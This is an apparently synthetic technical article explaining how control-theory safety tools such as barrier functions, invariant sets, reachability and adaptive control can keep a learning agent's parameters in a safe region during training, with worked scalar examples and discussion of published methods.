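# Applying reachability and invariant-set methods to an agent's own learning updates

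## What does it mean to treat learning as a system to be controlled?

Safe control is the part of control theory that deals with keeping a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a chemical reactor, out of dangerous states. An engineer models how the system changes, marks the states that must never occur, and looks for a set of safe states and a control rule that provably keeps the system in that set once it is there. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the exact condition under which a moving point cannot leave a given set.

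Machine learning produces motion too, of numbers instead of objects. A learning agent has a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and the policy depends on adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which are written together as θ. In a neural network they are the weights on the connections. Training changes them step by step according to an *update rule*, most often a gradient step:

θ⁺ = θ − η∇L(θ)

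θ⁺ stands for the next parameters and L for the loss, which measures how badly the policy does on some data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and η sets the length of the step. Many such steps trace a path through the space of possible parameter values. Some points on the path may give a policy that drives the car into a wall, even if the loss on the training data is low.

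Can the methods that keep a car on its track also keep an agent's parameters inside a safe region during training? Treating training as a dynamical system is not new. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) put gradient descent and its accelerated variants into the state, input and output form that control engineers use. Liu (2019), in *Deep Learning Theory Review*, recast optimisation algorithms as controllers, and *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms* (2026) treats them as a feedback loop between an update rule and a source of gradients. Most of this work uses control theory to study how quickly and reliably training converges to a good solution, whereas safety requires the parameters to stay inside the safe region throughout training.

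### The vocabulary, for a physical system

A physical system has a state x, a control input u that somebody chooses, and usually an uncontrolled disturbance d, such as wind. In discrete time, its dynamics are a rule for the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u, d). *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small model car on a race track. The car's state consists of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The car has to stay between the track boundaries and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second.

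A system can meet its constraints now and still be unsafe. A car ten centimetres from the wall and heading straight at it at 1.5 metres per second has not yet violated a constraint, but it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it needs more than a metre to stop. The *viable set* contains only the states from which some choice of control keeps the system within its constraints forever, whatever the disturbance does, so it excludes states like this one. For the car, which has no disturbance, Wang and colleagues computed the largest such set and found that it shrinks inward from the track edges as speed rises.

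Once the controller is fixed, the corresponding property is *forward invariance*, which means that every path that starts in the set stays in it. The *reachable set* contains every point the system can get to within a given number of steps, under any allowed disturbance. If it contains no dangerous states, the system is safe for that many steps. Engineers usually compute a somewhat larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one, and the excess can accumulate from step to step.

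A system with a single number for its state makes this easy to check by hand. Take

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

Without control, x grows by a fifth at every step. Suppose the controller is u = −kx, where k is its gain, so that x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x. With k = 1, the state shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. If a disturbance also adds or subtracts up to 0.1 at every step, a state that starts between −1 and 1 will be between −0.3 and 0.3 after one step and between −0.16 and 0.16 after two, and the bounds will approach ±0.125.

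Following every path like this is rarely possible, so control theorists mostly rely on functions that make it unnecessary. A *Lyapunov function* V is non-negative and never rises along the system's path. For the undisturbed example with k = 1, V(x) = x² works, since each step multiplies it by 0.04. A path that starts where V is at most c can never reach a point where V is larger than c. The drawback, as Ames and colleagues point out, is that this holds for every c, so a system that has come close to the centre cannot drift out again, even when there is plenty of safe room around it.

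A *barrier function* h asks for less. It is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and its rate of change has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α (the general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero). Deep inside the set, where h is large, the system may head for the edge quickly. Near the edge it has to slow down, and at h = 0 the condition forbids any further decrease, which is just Nagumo's condition. Integrating gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never gets below zero. The discrete form is

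h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ above 0 and at most 1.

After n steps, h is still at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value. A small γ lets h fall only slowly, while γ = 1 requires only that the next state be safe. Ames and colleagues show that for a closed and bounded set with a well-behaved boundary, the continuous condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so it excludes no set that some controller could keep invariant. The condition also pulls the system back if noise pushes it slightly outside the set.

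### From states to parameters

Now suppose that a learning algorithm tunes the gain k. The closed loop is stable when |1.2 − k| is below 1, which means k between 0.2 and 2.2. At k = 0.2 the state never decays, and at k = 2.2 it flips sign for ever without shrinking. A sensible designer wants some margin, say that the state lose at least a tenth of its size at each step. This requires |1.2 − k| ≤ 0.9, and the *safe parameter set*, the set of all parameters that meet the stated requirement, is the interval from 0.3 to 2.1. A barrier function for it is

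h(k) = 0.81 − (1.2 − k)²

The function is zero at both ends of the interval and largest at k = 1.2, where the controller brings the state to zero in one step. It does not involve the physical state x. The changing quantity is now k, which is updated by training.

The general form of training under control is θ⁺ = θ − ηg + v, where g is the gradient estimated from a random batch of data and v is a correction.

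| Physical system | Learning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State x | Parameters θ | The gain k |
| Dynamics | Update rule | A gradient step on k |
| Control u | Correction v to the update | Shortening or reversing a step |
| Disturbance d | Choice of data and sampling noise | Error in the estimated gradient |
| Unsafe set | Parameters whose policy breaks the requirement | k below 0.3 or above 2.1 |
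| Reachable set | Parameters that training could produce in n updates | From k = 1, with steps of at most 0.1: 0.3 to 1.7 after seven updates |
| Lyapunov function | A function of θ that no update raises | (1.2 − k)² |
| Barrier function | A function of θ that is non-negative exactly on the safe parameter set | 0.81 − (1.2 − k)² |

Many optimisers keep a running memory of past gradients that affects the next step, so the state must include that memory as well as θ. Sampling noise has no natural limit, so a worst-case reachability analysis has to impose one, for example by clipping every gradient to a maximum length. In the table's last column, this bound guarantees that seven updates from k = 1 are safe but leaves the eighth uncertain.

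The table omits the viable set because it is almost trivial here. Training, unlike a car, can stop instantly. If the correction v can cancel the whole update, every safe θ is viable because θ can always stay where it is, at least while the requirement and the world it refers to do not change. Computing the viable set, which takes up much of safe control for vehicles, is therefore largely unnecessary. The remaining problems are telling whether a given θ is safe and making progress without leaving the safe set.

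### Two sets that can be invariant

"The safe set is invariant" can refer to the physical state or to the learned gain, and the two claims are easy to confuse. In the undisturbed example, the interval from −1 to 1 is forward invariant for the physical state x when the gain is fixed at k = 1, or at any other value between 0.3 and 2.1. This is a property of the system under one fixed policy. Whether the interval from 0.3 to 2.1 is forward invariant for k under training updates depends on the learning algorithm, and needs a separate proof. Suppose k = 0.5 and a noisy gradient update changes it by −0.4. The proof that x stays bounded at k = 0.5 does not apply at the new gain of 0.1, where the loop multiplies x by 1.1 at every step.

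A set of parameters can also be invariant without being safe. An update rule might keep k between 0 and 3 forever, but that range includes unstable gains. The set therefore has to be defined by the behaviour the parameters produce. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They define the safe parameters as those whose policy keeps its expected costs under given limits, and call the set invariant if training that starts inside it never leaves.

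*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) combines both invariances for linear systems that have to get around obstacles. A barrier condition on the physical state keeps the system clear of the obstacles at every moment. An update method called safe gradient flow keeps the underlying controller stabilising at every training iterate, so training can stop at any point and still leave a usable gain. The two guarantees do not ensure that the system reaches its goal, because avoiding an obstacle can leave it stuck at a resting point elsewhere even though the underlying controller is stable. The training aims to remove such resting points.

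### Filters that correct actions

Much of the work that combines barrier functions with learning concerns only the physical state. It uses an *action filter*, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one, leaving the parameters unchanged. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) puts such a filter around a learning agent. At every time step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the action that satisfies the discrete barrier condition, with a safety margin for errors in the model of the dynamics. The policy changes only between trials, and the paper indexes time steps by t and policy iterations by k.

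The guarantee holds with high probability for the filtered controller, whichever learning algorithm it uses, provided that someone supplies a valid safe set and that a safe action always exists within the motor's limits. In simulation, a pendulum stayed within one radian of upright throughout training, although the filter's model had its mass and length wrong by 40%. In a simulated line of five cars, one of the two algorithms tested never learned to drive well but still had no collisions. This result supports the filter, but it also shows that the safety record is weak evidence about θ, since a poor policy and a good one had the same record.

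The scalar example shows why. Suppose the gain is k = 0.1, which is outside the safe parameter set, and a filter requires x to shrink by a tenth at each step. The policy proposes u = −0.1x, and the filter replaces it with the nearest acceptable input, −0.3x, so x shrinks as required. But the gain is still 0.1, so without the filter x would grow to 2.6 times its size in ten steps. While the filter is on, gains of 0.1, 0 and −5 all produce exactly the same motion, so a learner that judges gains by their results gets no signal to return to the safe interval.

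Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *CBF-RL*. They trained agents to cross a flat area with randomly placed obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 new layouts. The policy trained behind a filter reached its goal in 98.8% of runs with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A policy trained with no filter and no barrier term in its reward reached it in 51.4%, so in this task, training behind a filter left the policy less safe on its own than ordinary training did. They remedy this by adding a reward term that penalises proposals the filter would have to correct. A policy trained with both the filter and the reward term succeeded in 92.7% of runs with the filter off. Training with the reward term alone gave 91.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from the reward, though the filter made more of a difference when noise disturbed the agent's motion (91.7% with both, 87.6%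 with the reward term alone).

Yang and colleagues also had a humanoid robot climb stairs and avoid obstacles with no filter running, but this does not certify the policy. Their theorem bounds h for a controller that satisfies the barrier condition. The filtered actions satisfy it by construction, but the unfiltered policy may not. Cao and Borrelli (2026) state in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee. They trained a racing policy to imitate the filter's corrections and ran it without the filter, which cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%. They add that the conditions of their convergence analysis do not hold in the racing task.

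One can argue that θ doesn't need to be safe if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter, without any information about it, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each robot policy with the same filter in training and deployment, and treats this as critical to the method. Where a good model of the dynamics exists and the filter is sure to run, correcting actions is probably better than requiring a safe θ.

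The case for working on parameters applies when those conditions fail. A filter needs a function h over the states of the world, and for a language model nobody can write down such a function for "harmful". *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a barrier over the model's internal activations and uses it to steer them as the model runs. This is still an action filter, applied in a new setting. The proof covers the learned safe set under a simplified local model of how the activations change. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who copies them can run the model without the steering. If the system keeps learning after deployment, a filter designed for one policy's behavior may also work poorly for the next policy.

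### Why the translation is not automatic

In the scalar example, the safe parameter set is an interval and its barrier function fits on one line, but hardly any of this simplicity carries over to realistic cases.

The obvious obstacle to moving from states to parameters is size, because engineers chose the state space to be small, while the parameter space is large by design. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the classical way to compute a viable set, solves an equation over a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six dimensions. In *CBF-RL*, the barrier function for the humanoid's obstacle task needs only the robot's position in the plane, but the policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and it is small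 by current standards. Large language models have billions of parameters.

Shape is a less obvious obstacle, and it appears long before the numbers get big. The safe parameter set is usually not convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can pass through unsafe ones. *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control* (2022) has an example small enough to check by hand. The system is x⁺ = x + u with a two-dimensional state and u = −Kx, so the closed loop multiplies the state by I − K, where I is the identity matrix. The two gain matrices, written row by row, are

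K = [1, 0; −1, 1] and K′ = [1, −5; 0, 1]

With either K or K′, the state reaches zero in two steps. Their average gives the closed-loop matrix [0, 2.5; 0.5, 0], whose eigenvalues are about ±1.12, so the state can grow without bound. The straight line from K to K′ enters the unstable region about 28% of the way along and leaves it at about 72%. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives a similar pair in three dimensions. If the controller has access to only part of the state, the safe set can split into separate pieces. For systems with one input and one output, *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) bounds the number of pieces at half the number of state dimensions, rounded up. A learner that starts in the wrong piece will never reach the right one by taking small safe steps.

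The same pair of matrices also shows that an agent that learns while it operates can become unstable even when every gain it uses is stable by itself. If the agent switches between K and K′ at every step, the state can grow fivefold every two steps. A guarantee that every θ along the training path is safe therefore covers only each policy run on its own. It extends to the physical system if updates happen between runs, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues, or if a single Lyapunov function works for all the policies, as x² does for every gain in the scalar example's safe interval.

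The shape of the safe set is harder to handle when the policy is a neural network. Cao and Borrelli define safe parameters as those for which the policy's action lies in a safe set of actions at every training state. Each of these action sets is convex and easy to project onto, meaning that the nearest safe action is easy to find, but the set of safe parameters is generally neither. Because all states share the same weights, changing the weights to correct the action at one state also changes the actions at others.

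The remaining difficulty is finding h(θ). The scalar example has a formula because the number 1.2 was known and one line of algebra connects the gain to the behaviour. For a network, the requirement concerns what the policy does in every situation it may meet, which can be determined from θ only by running the policy. Cao and Borrelli's definition covers only training states, and they note that lasting safety needs the condition to hold at every state the system visits. Milosevic and colleagues prove that their safe set is invariant under an idealised continuous version of training with exact expected costs. A real algorithm takes finite steps and estimates those costs from a limited number of trials, so its iterates may leave the set, and their practical method includes a recovery step for when this happens.

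## When does a learning rule stay safe without a check at every step?

Some learning problems don't need a safety check on each new θ, because the update rule, the cost function or the form of the policy already excludes unsafe parameters. The oldest examples come from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs a system its designer does not fully know.

### Update rules derived from a Lyapunov function

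Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, when fixed gains would have limited an aircraft to a small part of its operating range. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule:

dθ/dt = −γe ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the tracking error, the gap between what the system does and what it should do, and γ is the learning rate. *Control-oriented meta-learning* (2022) describes the rule as essentially gradient descent on the accumulated squared error, so it is closely related to the methods that train neural networks today. The rule can also destabilise the system it tunes. The current error results from the gains used over the recent past, and if the adjustment lags too far behind, a correction can arrive after the error has changed sign and make it worse.

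In the 1960s Parks and others turned the design around. They chose a Lyapunov function first and derived the update rule from it. The simplest case is a system with one unknown number a:

dx/dt = ax + u

With the controller u = −k̂x, the state decays whenever k̂ is above a, but the designer doesn't know a. Let k* be any fixed gain above a, and take

V = x²/2 + (k̂ − k*)²/(2γ)

The first term measures the state and the second measures how far the gain is from k*. Along the system's path,

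dV/dt = −(k* − a)x² − (k̂ − k*)x² + (k̂ − k*)(dk̂/dt)/γ

The middle term is the troublesome one, because it is positive whenever k̂ is below k*. The update rule dk̂/dt = γx² makes the last term cancel it exactly, which leaves

dV/dt = −(k* − a)x²

This is never positive, so x and k̂ stay bounded, and one can show that x goes to zero. Neither a nor k* appears in the update rule, so the designer doesn't need to know them.

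The proof confines the pair (x, k̂), which is weaker than keeping k̂ inside the safe parameter set. With a = 1 and γ = 1, a path that starts at x = 1 and k̂ = 0, where the loop is unstable, follows the circle x² + (k̂ − 1)² = 2. The state rises to 1.41 as k̂ reaches 1, then falls to zero while k̂ settles at about 2.41. With γ = 0.01, the gain adapts more slowly and the state peaks at about 10. A designer who has to keep x below 2 can do so by making γ large enough, but needs an upper limit on a to calculate how large.

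The final gain of 2.41 depends on the starting point and reveals little about a. Annaswamy and Fradkov count this as an advantage, since the controller can work before it has learned the true parameters, or without ever learning them. To learn them, it would need *persistent excitation*, signals that keep varying enough to reveal every unknown parameter. Using the rule does require knowing which way u pushes x. If u acted on x with the opposite sign, the same update would raise k̂ as x grew, which would make x grow faster.

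### Parameter drift

The derivation leaves out disturbances. Suppose a constant push d acts on the system:

dx/dt = ax − k̂x + d

The state now never settles at zero, and k̂ keeps growing because dk̂/dt = γx² cannot be negative. Once k̂ is well above a, the state is roughly d/(k̂ − a), and k̂ − a grows as the cube root of 3γd²t. The disturbance adds xd to dV/dt. When x is small, this term can outweigh −(k* − a)x² however large k̂ already is, so V no longer bounds the gain.

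A large gain does no harm in the idealised model, but it can destabilise a real controller, which has delays. Suppose the controller recomputes its input ten times a second and holds it constant in between, with a, d and γ all equal to 1 and time in seconds. The loop is then unstable for any gain above about 20, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. k̂ drifts to that value in roughly 38 minutes, while x steadily shrinks, so the system seems to be improving. Then the oscillations begin to grow, which raises x² and drives k̂ up even faster.

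Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related failure called *bursting*. In their example, the closed loop multiplies the output by a − bθ at each step. With too little excitation, a disturbance can make θ drift until this factor is near −1, and the output starts to swing widely. The swings carry enough information to readjust θ, so the output settles, and then the drift can start again. A long period of steady output is therefore poor evidence that the parameters are staying in a good region.

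Persistent excitation prevents drift if it is strong enough relative to the largest disturbance. But operators often cannot perturb an aircraft or a reactor just to generate data for its controller, so engineers more often modify the update rule in one of three ways.

A *dead zone* stops the update whenever the error is below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 stops the drift near k̂ = 11, where the disturbance can no longer hold x more than 0.1 from zero. A threshold of 0.05 would let the gain climb to 21, where the system is already unstable. So choosing the threshold takes some knowledge of the disturbance, and the controller stops improving once the error is below the threshold.

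*Leakage* subtracts a small multiple of the parameter itself, as weight decay does in machine learning:

dk̂/dt = γ(x² − σk̂)

With σ = 0.01 the gain settles near 5.3 while the disturbance lasts. The leak continues after the disturbance ends, and within about three minutes k̂ falls below 1. The loop is then unstable until x grows enough to push the gain back up. After some swings like this, the system comes to rest with k̂ exactly equal to a, on the edge of the safe parameter set, and with x at 0.1 instead of zero. So leakage removes the drift, but without a disturbance it lowers a good gain until the loop becomes unstable.

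*Projection* drops any part of the update that would take the gain outside a range fixed in advance. The Lyapunov argument still holds if the range contains a suitable k*, but some gains in the range may be unsafe. If the designer knows that a is at most 1, the range from 2 to 15 contains only stabilising gains, even with the ten-times-a-second controller. If a could be anywhere from 1 to 30, no such range exists, because a = 1 requires a gain below about 20 and a = 30 requires one between 30 and 33. The range then has to include gains that are unsafe for the true system, so projection bounds the gain but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

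### The same design for deep networks

The cancellation in the scalar example works because the unknown number enters the dynamics linearly. A neural network's hidden weights enter nonlinearly, and Annaswamy and Fradkov show that no update rule makes the corresponding terms cancel in that case. Many neural-network controllers have therefore adapted only the output layer and kept the other layers fixed.

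Recent work adapts every layer and bounds what fails to cancel. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, fly a drone with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It starts with random weights, has no prior training, and learns in flight to compensate for unknown dynamics and noise. Its update law is

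dθ/dt = proj(ΓΦ′ᵀe − Γσθ)

Φ′ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights, e is the tracking error, and Γ is a matrix of learning rates. The first term corresponds to γx² in the scalar rule, and the rule also uses leakage and projection. The first term cancels the network's error to first order. The remaining error can grow with the square of the distance between the weights and their ideal values, so the theorem requires high enough gains and initial weights close enough to those values. Under these conditions, the tracking error and the weight error end up within a fixed radius and stay there with at least a stated probability.

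The drone flew a figure of eight for 240 seconds. Its error peaked at about 1.5 metres and fell within about ten seconds. The root-mean-square error over the flight was 0.2175 metres. The transformer had one encoder layer, one decoder layer and, by the paper's formula, about 40,000 weights.

Akbari and colleagues say that the bounded error validates the theorem, but this seems too strong. The theorem requires the leakage coefficient, among other gains, to outweigh the leftover error, and the flight used a coefficient of 10⁻⁶. With a coefficient that small, the condition could hold only if the network's output were almost exactly linear in its weights, so the proof probably doesn't cover the flight. They also didn't run a comparison flight with the adaptation switched off, so it is hard to tell how much the transformer contributed.

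Related papers vary the design. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) uses three separate networks, each with its own projection and leakage. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) adds stored data to the update, so that learning depends less on the system's current behavior. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) injects noise into the weight updates to explore, and proves that the errors still stay bounded in probability.

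All this work is limited for safety purposes because "bounded" only means bounded by some number that the analysis produces. A drone that must stay a metre from a wall needs that number to be below a metre, but the number depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, such as the network's best achievable accuracy.

### Costs that are infinite at the edge of the safe set

In adaptive control the designer has to construct V. In linear-quadratic control, where the cost adds up the squares of the state and the input over all time, the cost itself can do the job. For the scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −kx, starting from x = 1, the total cost is

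J(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²)

The denominator goes to zero as k approaches 0.2 or 2.2, the limits of stability, so J rises to infinity there. J is lowest, about 1.95, at k ≈ 0.79.

Suppose that learning starts at k = 0.3, where J is about 5.7. The gains that cost no more than this form the interval from 0.3 to 1.74, which lies strictly inside the stable range. An update that doesn't raise the cost cannot leave this interval, so the learner can stay stable without ever testing for stability. But a gradient step lowers the cost only if it is short enough. The slope at k = 0.3 is about −51, and a single step gives:

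| Step size | New gain | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 0.03 | 1.84 | 7.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.86 | Infinite (unstable) |

All three steps point in the right direction, but the largest one jumps over the stable range. An infinite cost at the boundary stops a learner only if its steps are too small to jump past it. The cost is so steep near the boundary that even a small step size can overshoot. At k = 0.21 the slope is about −5,200, so a step size of 0.01 would send the gain to 52.

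*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* proves that, for systems with any number of dimensions, plain gradient descent with a suitable constant step size converges to the best gain matrix, even though the set of stabilising gains is not convex. The suitable step size shrinks as the cost of the initial controller rises, as in the scalar example. The proof cannot rely directly on standard convergence results, because they assume that the slope of the cost changes at a limited rate, which is not true near the boundary of the stabilising set.

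The theorem assumes that the first controller is already stable, because an unstable one has infinite cost and no gradient to follow. One suggestion in the paper is to replace the infinite horizon with a finite one, but this also removes the protection. Over 20 steps, the scalar system's cost is only 20.8 at the boundary, k = 0.2, and it stays finite for gains beyond it. A learner that estimates its cost from short trials therefore measures a steep but finite rise at the boundary, where the infinite-horizon cost becomes infinite.

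When the dynamics are unknown, the method estimates the gradient by simulating slightly altered copies of the current gain and comparing their costs. With enough sufficiently long trials, the convergence result holds with high probability. However, the altered gains must also be stable. From k = 0.3, a change of 0.1 reaches the stability boundary, so on a real machine the trials could be riskier than the updates themselves.

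### Keeping a robustness margin

Stability is a weak requirement, and engineers usually also want a system to tolerate errors in its model. They often require this by limiting the H∞ norm, the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a disturbance. In the scalar system, if w is a disturbance added to the state x at each step, the factor from w to x is 1/(1 − |1.2 − k|). Limiting this factor to 5 narrows the acceptable gains to the interval from 0.4 to 2.0.

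The cost J does not help enforce this limit. At k = 0.4 it is only 3.2, and its value does not show where the boundary is. A learner at k = 1.9, where the slope is about 32, can take a step of size 0.048 and land at k ≈ 0.35. J falls from 9.0 to 4.0, so the step looks successful, but the amplification factor rises from 3.3 to 6.7.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, study this problem with costs designed for it, and prove that these costs too can stay finite at the edge of the robust set. An update that lowers the cost can therefore still leave the set, so its direction matters as well. They show that two methods stay in the robust set without checking the constraint or projecting onto it. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to account for how widely the state varies under the current policy. The Gauss-Newton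 method also corrects for how strongly a change of input affects the cost.

In the plain linear-quadratic example, the natural gradient rescales the slope by dividing it by the sum of squared states, which also goes to infinity at the boundary. At k = 0.21, this reduces a slope of −5,200 to about −103. With the largest step size that corresponds to Zhang and colleagues' rule, a natural gradient step moves the gain from 0.21 to 1.18, well inside the stable range, whereas a plain gradient step with the same step size would move it to about 49.

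Zhang and colleagues' proof uses the current controller's safety certificate to construct one for the next controller. For every robust gain matrix K, there is a matrix P that satisfies a set of inequalities certifying K. After a natural-gradient or Gauss-Newton step within a size limit, a slightly altered P satisfies the inequalities for the new gain, and the argument repeats at the next step. The step-size limit is ½ for Gauss-Newton and depends on P for the natural gradient. They leave open whether the plain policy gradient has the same property.

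This is about as close as the field has come to an inherently safe learning rule, but the conditions are strict. The system must be linear, the initial controller must already meet the constraint, and the proof uses exact gradients, which require a model of the dynamics. The Gauss-Newton step cannot be estimated directly from trial runs, and the natural gradient contains a matrix that is hard to estimate from them, so Zhang and colleagues use a related two-player game to derive a version that works from data.

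### How much gradient error a safe set tolerates

Real gradients contain errors, so it matters how large an error a sublevel set can withstand. If training moves in continuous time along the negative gradient plus an error d, the loss L satisfies

dL/dt ≤ −½‖∇L‖² + ½‖d‖²

The loss cannot rise while the error is smaller than the gradient. In the scalar example, the slope has a magnitude of about 51 at k = 0.3 and about 14 at k = 1.74, so the interval between them is forward invariant for any gradient error up to 14. Near the minimum, the gradient vanishes and even a small error can move the gain, but this is harmless because the edge is far away.

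Control theorists call a system *input-to-state stable* if a bounded disturbance causes a bounded deviation that shrinks with the disturbance. In *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow*, De Oliveira, Siami and Sontag (2023) ask whether training has this property when a network has more weights than it needs. They study a linear network with one hidden layer. With one input and one output, its weights are two vectors, P and Q, and the goal of training is to make PQᵀ equal a positive target number Y.

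This small problem already has a trap. When P and Q are both zero, the gradient is zero but the loss is not, and paths that start with P = −Q run straight into that point. The paper proves that the set where ‖P + Q‖ ≥ α, which excludes the trap, is forward invariant if the errors U and V in the two gradients satisfy

‖U‖ + ‖V‖ ≤ α(Y − α²/4)/√2

for α between 0 and 2√Y. With Y = 1 and α = 1, the set withstands a total error of 0.53. Inside it, an overall error of size 0.1 can leave a loss of at most 0.01 in the long run.

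De Oliveira and colleagues give an explicit invariant set in parameter space and the largest disturbance it can absorb. This kind of guarantee would be useful for a real network, but the result covers only one input and one output. With more of either, the gradient also vanishes at points away from the solution, and the argument no longer applies. The set protects progress in learning but does not guarantee that the network's outputs are acceptable during training. Unbounded sampling noise would also eventually exceed the disturbance bound.

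### Parametrisations with no unsafe values

The results so far restrict how the parameters move. An alternative is to describe the policy in such a way that every parameter value is safe. For the scalar system, replace the gain k with a new parameter φ, where

k = 1.2 + 0.9 tanh φ

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, k stays in the safe interval from 0.3 to 2.1 for every value of φ. The safe parameter set is now the whole number line, so no learning algorithm can leave it, whatever the step size. A step that is too large can still move φ to where tanh is almost flat and learning nearly stops.

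The formula contains the number 1.2, so using it correctly requires knowing the dynamics. If the true number were 1.4, a gain near 0.3 would multiply the state by about 1.1 at every step, but the parametrisation would still include this gain as safe.

For linear systems in general, the Youla parametrisation does the same for all stabilising controllers at once. It expresses each controller in terms of a freely chosen stable system, and every choice gives a stable loop. It also turns many design problems into convex ones. But the freely chosen system can have unlimited memory, so a computer has to work with a shortened version. Zhang and colleagues point out that shortening it gives up the guarantee of finding the best controller, and that the alternatives lead to optimisation problems that may need too much computation for large systems. They add that it is unclear how to apply the approach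 from data without first identifying a model.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, get the same effect with a neural network by limiting what it can choose. Their agent controls a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. At each decision, it picks a set of gains from a finite table rather than setting the thrust or torques directly. The designers have checked beforehand that every entry in the table stabilises the quadcopter, so the network's weights can take any value, and even a poor choice will be an acceptable one.

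The trained policy, two versions of it with some random choices, and a policy that chose entirely at random each controlled the drone in 40 simulated flights. None of the flights ended unsafely. The drone's largest pitch angle was 0.314 radians with the trained policy and 0.328 with random choices, so training made almost no difference to safety. Training did improve the average reward, which was −1,873 for the trained policy and −2,353 for the random one.

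The proof behind the table has a gap because switching between controllers that are each stable can be unstable, as the earlier example with the matrices K and K′ showed. Tsai and colleagues prove stability for each set of gains with a separate Lyapunov function, then conclude that the safe set is invariant under every choice. This conclusion would hold if one Lyapunov function covered the whole table, or if the agent had to keep each choice for long enough. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum holding time to avoid excessive switching, but they derive no safe value for it. The random policy averaged 987 switches in flights of 1,000 time steps without an accident, which suggests that these particular gains tolerate fast switching.

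The agent can learn a better schedule of gains for hovering, but the table also prevents it from discovering a manoeuvre that none of the listed controllers produces. Building the table requires a model of the drone accurate enough to cancel its nonlinear dynamics, and anyone with such a model could have designed a decent controller without learning. The method is therefore most useful where safety is well understood and only performance needs to improve.

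## How can a barrier function limit each policy update?

Outside linear systems and fixed tables of controllers, an update rule seldom excludes unsafe parameters by itself. The learner then has to limit each update, based on an estimate of how the update will affect safety. In reinforcement learning, the usual framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost V(θ) within a limit b. The cost might be the number of time steps a robot spends inside an obstacle. The natural barrier function is the remaining margin:

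h(θ) = b − V(θ)

This h describes an average over many runs, so a policy can meet the limit even if it crashes in a few of them. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) explains how to use the limit to bound the chance of failure in a single run. The designer counts 1 for every step outside the safe region and sets the limit at pγᵀ, where p is the acceptable probability of failure, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. The chance of ever leaving the region during a run is then at most p. For a 5% chance over 50 steps with γ = 0.98, the limit is very tight, at an average of 0.018 discounted unsafe steps per run.

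### A linear estimate of the cost

Lagrangian methods, a common way to enforce a cost limit, add the cost to the loss with a weight that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls afterwards. The weight rises only after a violation, so the policy tends to cross the limit several times before it settles.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits each update in advance. As Milosevic and colleagues describe it, CPO looks for the update with the highest estimated reward under two conditions. The new policy has to stay inside a *trust region*, which means that its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy, a measure of how differently the two choose actions, is at most δ. A linear estimate of the new cost also has to stay within the limit:

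V(θ) + ∇V(θ)ᵀΔ ≤ b

where Δ is the proposed change in the parameters.

In the scalar example, the linear estimate can accept an unsafe update. The safe gains run from 0.3 to 2.1, with h(k) = 0.81 − (1.2 − k)². At k = 2.0, h is 0.17 and its slope is −1.6. A straight line with this slope reaches zero after a step of 0.17/1.6 = 0.106, so an update to k = 2.106 passes the test. That gain is outside the safe set because the true h curves downward and falls faster than the line.

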